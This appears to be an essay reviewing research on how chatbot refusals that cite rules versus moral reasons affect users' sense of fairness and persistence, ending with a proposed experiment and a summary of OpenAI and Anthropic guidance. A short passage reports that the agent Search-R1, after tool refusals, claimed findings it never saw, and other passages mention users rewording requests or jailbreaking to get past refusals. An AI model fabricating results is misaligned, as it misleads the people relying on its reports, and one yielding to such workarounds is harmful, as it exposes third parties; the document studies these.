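In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study how removal explanations related to users' later behaviour. Using topic modelling, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together, they found that many explanations taught users about the community's norms. They then used regression to model later posts and removals. Offering an explanation was associated with lower odds that moderators would remove the user's future posts, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

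The improvement was in the community that gave the explanation, according to a one-line summary in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023). An explanation may therefore teach people one community's rules without making them more careful elsewhere. If the same is true of chatbots, a tenant who learns why a chatbot withholds home addresses won't necessarily change what they ask about other topics.

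However, moderators don't choose at random which removals to explain. A newcomer who forgot to tag the title probably gets a friendly note, but would have done better next time anyway, while a spammer's post is removed without comment. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules and more patient moderators.

A later study has the same weakness. The UF Warrington College of Business reports that Liangfei Qiu and a co-author examined more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 Reddit communities. Removal was associated with fewer later violations and with posts that received more upvotes, and the association was stronger when users had received an explanation. The paper, *Balancing Acts*, compares two theories, that moderation provokes a backlash and that people learn from it. The results favour learning, at least for removals. Bans, which stop people from posting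 altogether, more often cause resentment and defiance.

### Removal without a reason

Removal may improve behaviour even without an explanation. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, found that removing people's comments reduced their later violations in ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debate. A study that compares explained removals with no removal would therefore overstate the explanation's effect.

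*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) compared deleting Facebook comments with hiding them. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke fewer rules afterwards, and this improvement lasted. They also posted less, but that effect faded. Hiding comments had small and statistically insignificant effects.

One possible reason is that authors knew about the deletions. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reviews earlier Facebook research and points out that removal came with a notice to the author, while filtering did not. People can hardly adjust to a decision they never hear about, and partial compliance has the same drawback. But deletion is also harsher than hiding, so the notice may not explain the whole difference.

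Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomized trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second, Nextdoor hid offensive posts from half of the participants, which cut their views of such posts by 95 per cent. They went on posting as before, and wrote as many offensive posts and comments as the other half. This is good evidence that seeing less offensive content doesn't make people politer. It is weak evidence about silent refusals, because the trial varied what people saw, not whether Nextdoor hid their own posts.

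### Fair procedures and cited rules

According to the theory of procedural justice, people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think it was made fairly, which is one reason explanations could work. The psychologist Tom Tyler applied the idea to the law in 1990, arguing that people obey rules they regard as legitimate and fairly enforced. Legitimacy here means that people accept an authority's right to decide and feel obliged to follow its decisions.

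In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) say a procedure seems fair when it involves the people affected, upholds ethical standards, treats cases impartially and consistently, and allows for correction. They distinguish this from outcome fairness, which is whether the result itself is just. The tenant could accept that a chatbot treats everyone alike and still think it unjust to withhold the address from somebody owed a deposit.

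A policy-based refusal meets some of these conditions. "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses" implies that nobody else would get the address, so the tenant has no reason to feel singled out. But the tenant had no say in the guideline, and the refusal doesn't offer a way to challenge it or show that it has an ethical purpose. The theory therefore predicts that citing a rule should work better than giving no reason, and better still if the chatbot also says what the rule protects and how the user can object.

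An ethics-based refusal supplies the purpose, but may look less impartial if the tenant takes it as a personal suspicion.

### What Reddit users consider fair

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users whose posts had just been removed. Over seven days, a program sampled recent posts, waited three hours, and sent a questionnaire to users whose posts moderators had removed. About 8 per cent of the people contacted replied, giving 907 usable responses. Most respondents were men, and more than half were between 18 and 24.

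Sixty per cent of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24 per cent agreed. Two in five hadn't known about it until they received the questionnaire. Only 360 of the 907 respondents said they had received an explanation.

The table shows how strongly several factors were related to perceived fairness and to how likely people said they were to post in the community again. The coefficients are standardized. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship, and a negative one means the outcome goes down as the factor goes up. They come from separate models, some of which include only the people to whom a question applied.

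| What the user reported | Perceived fairness | Likelihood of posting again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.384 | 0.088 |
| The explanation contained new information | 0.200 | Not significant |
| Had expected the removal | 0.334 | 0.083 |
| Found the community's rules clear | 0.170 | 0.223 |
| Had read the rules before posting | −0.314 | Not significant |
| Spent longer on the post | −0.118 | −0.136 |

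Explanations were much more closely related to fairness than to posting again. If we ignore the other variables in the models, squaring the coefficients gives a rough idea of how much of the variation each relationship accounts for:

fairness: 0.384² ≈ 15%

posting again: 0.088² ≈ 0.8%

People can therefore consider a decision much fairer without planning to behave very differently. The second measure also captures only the intention to post again, and posting again isn't the same as following the rules. Whether people thought the explanation came from a human or a bot made no difference, as in the larger study of posts. Many Reddit moderators paste in ready-made texts, so human and bot explanations may have read much alike.

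Reddit users who had read the rules were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair. Some complained that the rules were subjective or hard to follow, and others were sure they had complied. One had spent half an hour on a post and insisted that "there was nothing against reddit's (or the subreddit's) rules". Citing a rule seems to make a decision more acceptable only if people understand the rule and agree that it covers their case.

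Chatbot users usually have more trouble finding the rule. A Reddit community can display its rules next to the posts, whereas the tenant would have to find out whose guideline the chatbot meant and then look for it. But the tenant has probably put less effort into one question than the author put into that post, which might make the refusal easier to accept.

### A link to the guidelines

The survey could not separate the effect of an explanation from the kind of person or community that receives one. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning explanations in an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants judged a decision by a human or an algorithm to delete a comment containing either hate speech or profanity. They saw no explanation, a link to the community guidelines, or a specific reason.

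Sending people to the guidelines lowered their trust and made the outcome seem less fair. In its summary of the research, the Social Science Research Council advises moderators to give a specific reason for removing something instead of a general explanation. Contrary to their expectations, Gonçalves and colleagues also found that people considered algorithms more transparent than human moderators, especially when there was no explanation.

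This is the closest moderation research comes to testing a policy-based refusal. It is evidence against vague references to rules, but not against citing rules at all. A link to the guidelines leaves readers to work out which one applies, while "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses" states the rule. The specific reason in such an experiment could itself be a rule, such as one against attacking people for their religion.

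The participants were also bystanders whose own comments had not been removed. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a link would make authors post the same thing again. The tenant has a personal stake in the answer and may care more about getting the deposit back than about whether the procedure is transparent.

### Bots, moderators and later violations

Rules could still have an advantage if they make a decision seem less personal. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, looked for such an advantage in 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They used account names to divide the explanations into those from bots, from shared accounts of moderator teams and from personal accounts. They then estimated how likely each user was to have reacted in one of three ways. Self-censorship meant a sharp drop in posting,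 resistance meant an unusually high rate of further removals, and compliance meant neither:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Users complied most when the message came from a bot. Their compliance was 0.045 higher than with personal accounts and 0.078 higher than with team accounts. They were also the least likely to stop posting. Zhou and colleagues think that people see a bot's message as a rule being applied routinely rather than as a judgement of them, so they feel less threatened. If that is right, it supports the case for policy-based refusals, which also present the decision as routine.

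But bots and humans dealt with different problems. The published counts imply that 55 per cent of the bots' explanations concerned problems with the user's account, compared with 15 per cent of those from personal accounts. Only 0.5 per cent of the bots' explanations concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7 per cent of those from team accounts. Compliance was lower for harmful content than for formatting mistakes, whoever wrote the message (0.765 against 0.878). Compliance was still higher after bots' explanations within each type of violation, so the mix of violations doesn't fully explain the difference. But bots may still have handled the simpler cases within each type, such as forbidden words, while humans dealt with subtler and more determined offenders.

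Longer messages were also associated with more resistance, most strongly for harmful content, while messages that gave causes and reasons were associated with less. Messages that connected their statements logically met with less resistance when the problem was formatting, but more when it was the user's account. A warm tone was associated with less resistance, and addressing the user directly in positive terms with more.

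These patterns are hard to turn into advice. Most users had almost no later removals, so resistance varied little. Moderators may write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble, so the length may be a result of the trouble rather than a cause. Someone who misunderstands a formatting rule twice may count as resistant, although "resistance" suggests defiance. Because everyone in the data received an explanation, the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

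Zhou and colleagues also question the earlier research by asking whether people who stay after an explanation have accepted the norms or learned to get around them. The two may be hard to tell apart on Reddit, where moderators often want authors to correct and resubmit their posts. A chatbot developer would welcome the tenant asking for a business address instead, but not rewording the request to extract the home address.

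### Taking responsibility on Wikipedia

An older experiment on Wikipedia gives some evidence against impersonal refusals. When experienced editors undo a newcomer's change to an article, their software can send the newcomer a standard message. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) had the software choose at random among three versions of this message for about two weeks in 2011.

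The usual version was institutional and passive. It told newcomers that an edit "has been reverted, as it appears to be unconstructive", and instructed them to practise on a test page and read an introduction to editing. In the two personal versions, the editor gave a username, took responsibility for undoing the change and invited questions. Only one of these kept the instructions.

Of the 4,512 people who received a message, 2,451 read it within a month, and the analysis covers only these readers. Excluding the others probably introduced little bias, since newcomers saw the same notification for every version of the message. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the personal messages were much more successful on a variety of measures. However, people who received the personal version with instructions made fewer later edits to articles. The researchers had predicted that both personal versions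 would increase editing.

These results may differ from the Reddit results partly because success was defined differently. The aim on Wikipedia was for newcomers to stay and talk to experienced editors, while Zhou and colleagues counted how often moderators had to act again. If a chatbot's refusal led to more conversation, the tenant might be usefully clarifying the request or arguing at length about the address.

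The Wikipedia experiment also varied who took responsibility, not whether the message cited a rule or a harm. The closest parallel in AI refusals is the difference between "I won't share that" and "Sharing addresses is not permitted". Even this comparison is loose, because a newcomer could write to the editor who had made the decision and get an answer from them. A chatbot that says "I" can answer too, but it can't reconsider its developer's policy.

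### Shops and robots

In customer service, "It's our policy" often refers to a rule that protects the company. Explaining the rule's purpose may do less good there than on Reddit, where rules mostly serve the community, or in the tenant's case, where a guideline protects the landlord. A shop's bot that refuses free shipping could give the honest, specific reason that shipping costs the shop money, but the customer might well take this as the opening of a negotiation. Customers also have options the tenant lacks, such as asking for a manager or threatening to buy elsewhere.

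Research on robots has paid more attention to how forceful a refusal should be. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Ryan Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams argue that a robot's refusal of an unethical command should threaten the speaker's face, or public self-image, in proportion to how wrong the command is. When the two didn't match in their tests, people found the refusals too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked the robot less.

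Terran Mott, Aaron Fanganello and Tom Williams followed this up in *What a Thing to Say!* (2024), which compared ways to refuse politely. People expected robots to adjust their politeness but not to copy human manners exactly, and considered direct, formal language more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal language.

Both results could apply to chatbots, which also have to refuse requests that range from slightly doubtful to plainly criminal. The tenant's question is ambiguous, so a mild refusal would fit it better than the open criticism that Li and colleagues found in most current models' refusals of harmful requests. A formal, direct refusal may also suit a chatbot because it has no friendship with the user to protect.

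But these experiments, like the one in which a warehouse robot declined to block an emergency exit, measured how people judged a refusal, not whether they would have repeated the command. Physical presence may also make a refusal more final. If a robot won't carry a pallet, the worker has to move it or find someone else to do it, whereas the tenant can retype the question in a few seconds.

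## Does citing a rule lead users to look for a way around it?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly on chatbot users. Studies of rules, robots and loopholes make the idea plausible, but they support the early steps of the argument better than the last. There is also a good case that moral reasons provoke more persistence than rules do.

A forum post, *AI Could Turn People Down a Lot Better Than It Does*, argues that bureaucratic refusals turn users against a chatbot's safeguards. It compares the refusals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to those of a motor vehicle office. People are used to getting around bureaucracies, so a refusal that sounds like one motivates them to get around it too, and repeated refusals teach them what to reveal and what to leave out. The author was once told to retake a driving test after mentioning ten years spent abroad, so they went to another office and didn't mention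 those years. The author says people who heard this story in person were always pleased.

The post gives no data, and it blames several things at once, including repetition, vague boundaries and false claims of inability. The narrower claim, that citing a rule sends users looking for a workaround, rests on four premises:

1. A refusal that cites a rule places the obstacle outside the chatbot.
2. It therefore implies that the chatbot has no objection of its own.
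3. The user infers that a request outside the rule's wording would succeed.
4. The user acts on this inference.

A tenant who reads "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses" would conclude that the chatbot is willing to help but not allowed to. The tenant would then suppose that the guideline might not cover a differently worded question, and type one.

Each premise depends on the one before, so the share of users who look for a workaround for this reason is a product:

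share = P(outside) × P(no objection) × P(loophole) × P(acts)

Each probability after the first applies only to users who have taken the previous steps. Suppose 90 per cent of users see the rule as external, 60 per cent of those think the chatbot has no objection, half of those expect a reworded request to work, and a fifth of those try one. The result is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 5 per cent of all users. These figures are invented, but they show that the hypothesis could describe correctly how many people reason and still change the behaviour of only a few. (A few per cent would matter a great deal to a company that refuses millions of requests.)

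### Is the obstacle outside the chatbot?

A refusal that cites a policy places the obstacle outside the chatbot almost by definition, but users may not hear it that way. The chatbot says "my guidelines", and its developer's rules shape everything it writes, so a user might see little difference between the chatbot and its rules. People also have rules of their own, and salespeople considered a refusal firm when a customer cited one. A user could likewise take "my guidelines" as a statement of principle. "The company that runs me doesn't allow it" would place the obstacle outside the chatbot much more clearly.

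### Does the chatbot seem to have no objection?

People draw conclusions about a machine's willingness from small details of its wording. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 people to imagine a robot with some ethical training in front of two important laboratory computers. Participants answered three questions on seven-point scales, then read that someone had told the robot to destroy "the computer" and that the robot had asked whether they meant the left one or the right one. Participants then answered the questions again.

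| Belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would think it permissible to destroy a computer | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| The robot would comply | 4.15 | 5.17 |
| It would actually be permissible | 2.38 | 3.83 |

The robot's question implied that it was prepared to go ahead, even though it had not agreed to anything. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams repeated the experiment with videos of a real robot and added a control group, in which the person asked the robot to inspect a computer instead of knocking it over. As before, the robot's question about knocking over a computer misled people about its intentions and weakened their sense that the act was wrong.

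A refusal that cites a guideline could have a milder version of this effect, because it doesn't mention a moral objection where people might expect one. A robot that says its arms are too weak when someone asks it to fetch a colleague's bag likewise invites the conclusion that it would otherwise be willing. But both experiments used a question that implied "yes", while a refusal says "no", so they show that people infer intentions from a machine's wording but don't show that people infer willingness from a cited rule.

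Citing a rule also implies that the system is able to do what the user asked. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes five tests that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for a robot deciding whether to adopt a goal. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would violate a norm. A refusal based on the last test suggests that the robot passed the earlier ones. The tenant may therefore assume, quite possibly wrongly, that the chatbot has the landlord's address and is holding it back. Trying again would then seem more worthwhile than it would after "I don't have access to address records".

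Some users won't believe that a chatbot has objections of its own, whatever it says. To them, "I won't share that" followed by a moral reason and "my guidelines don't allow it" are both text that a company trained the chatbot to produce. If most users think this way, they see an outside authority behind both refusals, so its presence can't explain any difference in how they respond.

### Does a rule suggest a loophole?

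Psychologists have long distinguished moral norms from conventions. In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel and colleagues began asking children whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting or pulling hair would still be wrong. *Questioning origins* reports that Turiel saw people as treating moral norms as universal and conventions as local, though researchers have debated for decades how to separate the two.

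A refusal that cites only a guideline presents the boundary as a convention, which holds only because someone set it. A refusal that names the risk of harassment presents the boundary as a moral matter, and the tenant can't change that risk by rewording the question. This supports the hypothesis, but the children were judging the act rather than the teacher's wording, and they still considered hitting wrong when the teacher allowed it. Users who already see why a request is harmful probably don't need the chatbot to tell them. The stated reason should matter most for requests whose harm is easy to overlook, such as a request for an address.

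Research on loopholes suggests the same. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) had 360 adults read short stories in which one person tells another to do something and the other complies, openly defies the instruction or exploits a loophole. In a neutral story, someone who is told "no bouncing balls in the kitchen" bounces the ball in the living room instead. In a moral one, a friend tells a man to put back a package he took from a neighbour's porch, and he does but then takes a different one.

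In the neutral stories, participants expected a loophole to cause less trouble than defiance, by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and thought the other person would find it funnier. In the moral stories, the difference in expected trouble shrank to 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant, and participants did not expect the other person to laugh. A second study, in which 150 people compared the two responses directly, again found that loopholes helped less in moral stories, but did not find that they made matters worse than defiance. The later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment with 453 people and reports a similar effect of moral context on blame, permissibility and offence.

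If people think of a chatbot's guideline as they think of the housemate's rule about the kitchen, rewording the request may seem clever and harmless. But Parece and colleagues used different acts in the two sets of stories, and testing the hypothesis would require describing the same act once as against the rules and once as harmful. Participants also judged other people's behaviour, and may be stricter or more lenient about their own.

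A user who exploits a loophole may still think that a rule's intention matters. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) found in *The letter versus the spirit of the law* that people can blame someone for violating a law's intention even if that person kept to its literal meaning. But users have to know the intention to respect it. "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses" leaves a tenant who wants a landlord's address to guess whether the guideline exists to protect landlords from harassment or the company from lawsuits. A tenant who guesses the second may sincerely believe that a question about a landlord who owes money is acceptable.

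A vague rule is easier to get around. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports experiments with 3,226 people in the United States, in which ambiguity substantially reduced compliance with rules and made people less disapproving of those who bent them. A chatbot's guidelines are ambiguous to almost all users, because few have read them.

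This is an argument against mentioning rules vaguely, and it may even favour stating them precisely. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018) reports that specific instructions improved performance over a vague standard when people needed guidance, as they did in an editing task. But those people were trying to follow the instructions. People sometimes worry that a precise rule shows readers exactly what it leaves out, and a tenant who wants the address has a reason to read such a rule less cooperatively.

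Users are also often right to expect that a reworded request will succeed. Models do answer some requests that they refused in another form, and the change is sometimes justified. Users can learn this from any refusal, so someone who has seen it happen may try again even if the refusal doesn't mention a guideline.

### Would users act on it?

People follow rules more willingly than this hypothesis implies. The experiments in *Why people follow rules* show that rule-breaking is contagious but remains moderate. Most rule-following comes from unconditional respect for rules and from what people think others expect of them. Incentives and concern for others increase compliance, but people follow rules even without them.

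However, these rules apply to the people following them, whereas a chatbot's guideline applies to the chatbot. A tenant who rewords the question isn't sharing anyone's address, so respect for rules may not affect what the tenant does. Similarly, most people wouldn't consider it rule-breaking to ask a second shop assistant for a refund after the first cited store policy, even if they would never break a store's rules themselves.

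Molleman and colleagues conclude that many people follow rules until they have an opportunity to break them for their own benefit. Chatbot users have plenty of opportunity, since a new attempt takes seconds and usually has no witness. One motive for using a loophole is to avoid the trouble that open defiance would bring, but openly defying a chatbot has no such consequences. A user can insist, or demand an answer in capital letters, as safely as they can reword the request, so rewording makes sense only if they think it is more likely to work.

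Users' behavior gives only weak support to this last step. Most write nothing more in the same conversation after a refusal, and on Reddit, users who received routine explanations from bots complied slightly more than those who received them from people. Neither finding isolates the effect of citing a rule, but they suggest that most people who are told about a rule don't press further, at least for the moment.

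### Reactance

Another explanation for workarounds concerns users' motivation more than their inferences. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that seems to be under threat. People who feel restricted become uncomfortable, often angry, and want the restricted option more, so they may choose it just to show that they can. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), how strongly people react depends on how important the freedom is to them and how serious the threat seems. Researchers typically test reactance by giving one group a gentle recommendation ("consider doing it responsibly") and another a command ("you have to stop it").

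Reactance could lead users to look for workarounds even if they didn't believe that a reworded request would succeed. But it doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about rules. "Not allowed" sounds like a restriction, which should provoke reactance. But the guideline restricts the chatbot, while a moral reproach tells users how they ought to behave, which may feel like the greater threat.

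*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured reactance to a chatbot's tone. In the study, 158 people in the United States imagined that they had decided to change a habit but were about to give in. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure who had resolved to eat better was planning a fast-food meal. Participants told the chatbot about the plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles. The direct version made statements like "You should not use a hosepipe" (from another scenario). The polite version asked whether they had considered something else. The verbal leakage version let slip a criticism and then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "hmm".

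Each participant had two such conversations in the same style, one about a personal matter and one about a societal matter, such as voting or saving water. They rated the messages on seven-point scales and described in their own words how the response had affected their intentions. A researcher who didn't know which style each person had seen sorted these descriptions by how willing the person was to change.

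| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| No intention to change | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The direct chatbot made people angrier than the polite one and persuaded fewer of them. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting it was right. Another said the chatbot had no business pushing people to vote. But average anger was low in every group, so most people were mildly irritated at worst. Some participants also found the polite chatbot bland and easy to forget.

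The chatbot gave advice rather than refusing a request, so participants could have the imaginary burger whatever it said. A user who has been refused has to act to get what the chatbot withheld. Spite is also easy to express in a questionnaire, where nobody has to act on it.

The comparison also mixes tone with explanation. Cox and colleagues told the model behind the direct chatbot that it didn't need to add reasoning, while the other two versions could include it, so some of the anger at the direct version may be a reaction to the missing explanation. None of the versions cited a rule. "You should not" is closer to the rebuke in some ethics-based refusals than to "my guidelines don't allow it", so the results are better evidence against scolding users than against mentioning a policy.

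A refusal that provokes less reactance won't necessarily lead to fewer repeated requests. Cox and colleagues mention an experiment by Johnson and others on refusing a friend's request with words such as "can", "may" and "should". People considered these refusals polite, but the wording did not necessarily deter the friend from asking again.

### The case for the opposite effect

Users may persist less when a refusal cites a rule than when it gives a moral reason. Experiments on refusals between people suggest that a refusal feels less like a slight when its cause lies outside the speaker, which leaves users less need to defend themselves. A tenant who only wants a deposit back may feel accused by a moral reason, and defending oneself usually means making the request again.

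In a similar comparison from negotiation research, Lee and Ames (2017), in *"I can't pay more" versus "It's not worth more"*, compared buyers who explained a low offer by their limited means with buyers who criticized what the seller was offering. Across four studies, sellers made better counteroffers to the buyers who cited limited means and trusted them more. Sellers seem to have taken "I can't pay more", but not criticism, as a sign of the buyer's real limit.

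If users understand a guideline the way they would a buyer's budget, they will take it as final and not look for a gap in it. But a guideline's boundaries depend on how someone interprets its words, while a budget is an amount that wording can't change. The result also isn't settled, since *Rationales in Salary Negotiations Decrease Counteroffers* (Clark and Thorsteinson, 2020) found no difference between the two kinds of reason.

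Substantive reasons also give people something to dispute. In *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion*, Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy (2011) asked 48 students to play the buyer of an apartment. All saw an asking price of $190,000, and half also read a justification citing the renovated building, the elevator and a nice park nearby. Among the 39 who replied, those who saw only the price offered an average of $131,100, while those who also read the justification offered $116,947. Similar numbers replied in both groups, so the justification lowered the offers without affecting whether people replied.

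Maaravi and colleagues explain that a justification looks like an attempt to persuade, which prompts people to search for counterarguments and may also cause reactance. Their main experiments confirmed that reasons backfire when counterarguments are easy to find. If the chatbot says that sharing an address could expose the landlord to harassment, the tenant can easily reply that the request is about a court claim. It is harder to argue with "My guidelines don't allow it" without knowing what the guidelines say.

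An empty reason can sometimes satisfy people as well as a real one. Maaravi and colleagues describe a well-known study by Ellen Langer and others, in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting for a copy machine. When that person had five copies to make, 94 per cent agreed after a real reason, 93 per cent after an empty one and 60 per cent after none. With 20 copies, the shares were 42, 24 and 24 per cent, so the empty reason no longer helped. The study tested reasons for making a request, not for refusing one, but a guideline that the user can't read is close to an empty reason. It may satisfy a user with an idle question but not one who needs the answer for a court date.

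Disputing a reason is different from looking for a workaround. A tenant who says "I only need it for the court" is clarifying the request. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* treats such disputes as part of how refusals should work. The machine gives grounds that a person may be able to refute, the person can try to override the refusal, and the machine then reconsiders the command. Both sides of the debate could therefore be right, because users may argue more when given moral reasons and quietly reword more when given a rule, while persisting about as much overall.

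The votes that Pasch analysed don't show whether citing a rule leads users to look for a way around it, because a vote against an ethical refusal doesn't record what the user typed next.

### Attempts that no refusal provoked

A more basic objection is that refusals may not prompt most jailbreak attempts, since most of the WildChat story trees that contained a jailbreak attempt began with one. Earlier refusals may still have taught these users to open that way, but the logs can't show where they learned it. They could just as well have picked it up from friends or online forums, or have wanted to test the system from the start.

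If the habit explanation is right and people learn to evade from refusals that cite rules, new users who get mostly such refusals should begin more of their later conversations with jailbreak attempts than new users who get other kinds.

### What the existing experiments leave out

Li and colleagues say they did not test whether refusal styles affect trust, shame or attempts to negotiate the boundary, and Zheng and colleagues collected only ratings.

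*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) varies the wording of a refusal and records persistence, but in AI agents rather than human users. The agents were asked questions, some of them unanswerable, and used a search tool that could refuse to return results. Two of the agents, Haiku and Qwen3-8B, declined to answer in 83.7 per cent of unanswerable cases when the refusal included an explanation, 79.5 per cent when it was a bare marker, and 79.4 per cent when the tool returned an empty list of results instead.

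Other agents kept searching. Search-R1 almost never declined to answer. It searched more after refusals, and in 72 per cent of its wrong answers to these questions it described finding something it had never seen. On one set of questions, Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3 searches per question, rewording its searches, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. So explanations helped a little with agents that already tended to stop. But software doesn't take offence, and a tool that returns nothing isn't withholding anything on principle, so these results tell us little about how a tenant would react to reading about a guideline.

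### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to refuse the same request with different wordings and record what people do next. The tenant's question suits this test because a chatbot could have no access to address records, have a guideline against sharing home addresses, and put someone at risk by sharing one, so it could truthfully give any of these reasons.

| Group | Refusal |
|---|---|
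| Bare | "I can't help with finding that home address." |
| Capacity | "I can't help with that, because I don't have access to address records." |
| Policy | "I can't help with that, because my guidelines don't allow sharing home addresses." |
| Ethics | "I can't help with that, because sharing a home address can put someone at risk." |

All four refusals begin with the same words and offer no alternative, and the three that give a reason are about the same length. The ethics version mentions a harm without criticizing the tenant. A fifth group could receive the ethics version with a scolding added, which would separate the effect of the scolding from that of the moral reason.

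To test this, researchers would randomly assign each user one refusal wording and keep it the same throughout the study, even in new conversations. The chatbot would have to refuse the same requests in every group, and participants should want the answers for reasons of their own. A chatbot provider could run this study on requests it already refuses, changing only the sentence that users see.

The researchers would record what each user does next, across all their conversations, for, say, 24 hours. The user might leave, add a relevant fact, accept a narrower answer, dispute the reason, repeat the request, reword it or attempt a jailbreak. Coders should label these messages without seeing the preceding refusal, so that their expectations about rules don't influence the labels. Separate categories would show whether moral reasons lead users to argue and rules lead them to reword their requests.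 The researchers would have to ask users afterwards whether they had tried a rival chatbot.

The number of users depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 17 per cent of users retry after a policy-based refusal and 12 per cent after an ethics-based one. The first figure borrows from the rate at which WildChat users resent story prompts after refusals, which is only a rough guide to how often people would retry here. For a comparison of two proportions, the number needed in each group is approximately:

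n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent test, which would wrongly report a difference in one of 20 experiments if the wordings had the same effect. The value 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, so the experiment would detect a true difference of this size four times in five. With the two retry rates:

n = 7.85 × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.05² ≈ 775

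Testing four wordings would therefore take about 3,100 users. That is enough if the researchers decide in advance that their main comparison is between the policy and ethics wordings. Comparing all six pairs without raising the risk of a false positive requires a standard correction, which increases the number to about 1,195 users per wording.

Smaller effects take many more users to detect. Detecting a difference in retry rates of 17 against 15 per cent would take about 5,270 users per wording. Jailbreak attempts are rarer than retries, so detecting a difference of 2.7 against 1.8 per cent would take about 4,260. An academic laboratory would struggle to recruit that many people with a real reason to ask, but a large provider could quickly find them among its users.

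The same experiment could test each premise separately. After the 24 hours, the researchers could ask users who they thought had decided to refuse, whether they thought the chatbot itself saw anything wrong with the request, and whether they thought a differently worded question would have worked. Asking the last question earlier might give users the idea of rewording their requests. If people in the policy group more often expected rewording to work but didn't retry more often, the hypothesis would be right about what users infer but wrong that they retry more as a result.

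## What should a refusal say, and must its stated reason be true?

Nobody has yet measured which stated reason leads to the least persistence, so developers have to use other grounds to choose what their chatbots say. In their published guidance, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both want a chatbot to be open about refusing, but they are less demanding about reasons.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

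Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic was replacing a simple list of principles with a constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its passage on declining, which says Claude may keep its reasons to itself if it considers this prudent, but should make clear that it isn't helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". If Claude helps only in part, it should either do its best or make the shortfall clear, and not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best.

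By this standard, Claude could tell the tenant "I won't help with that" without explaining why, but it could not give vague advice about leases and let the tenant think that was the best it could do. The comparison with a conscientious objector fits less well when a chatbot cites its guidelines, because an objector acts on their own conscience, while the chatbot attributes its refusal to someone else's decision.

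The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to be explicit when they cannot fulfil an instruction, with exceptions to protect confidential information. It also promised ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI said it would provide this mainly through the Spec itself, so a user who wanted the reason for a refusal might have to find it in a long document. OpenAI encouraged outside businesses to follow the same principle but did not require it, so a shop could have its bot refuse free shipping without explaining the shop's rule.

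The Spec has changed several times since GPT-5 came out. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision changed the refusal style to "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make responses more helpful and transparent. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 29, 2026 version dropped most of the Spec's style rules.

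One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A refusal that falsely claims the model is unable to help would violate this value. Mowshowitz found that the Spec's "red line" principles, which contained the promise about rules and reasons, had not changed. The new version also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but the decision remains the user's. That passage is about how to help people rather than how to refuse them, though refusals that lecture are hard to reconcile with it.

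### Judging the answer instead of the request

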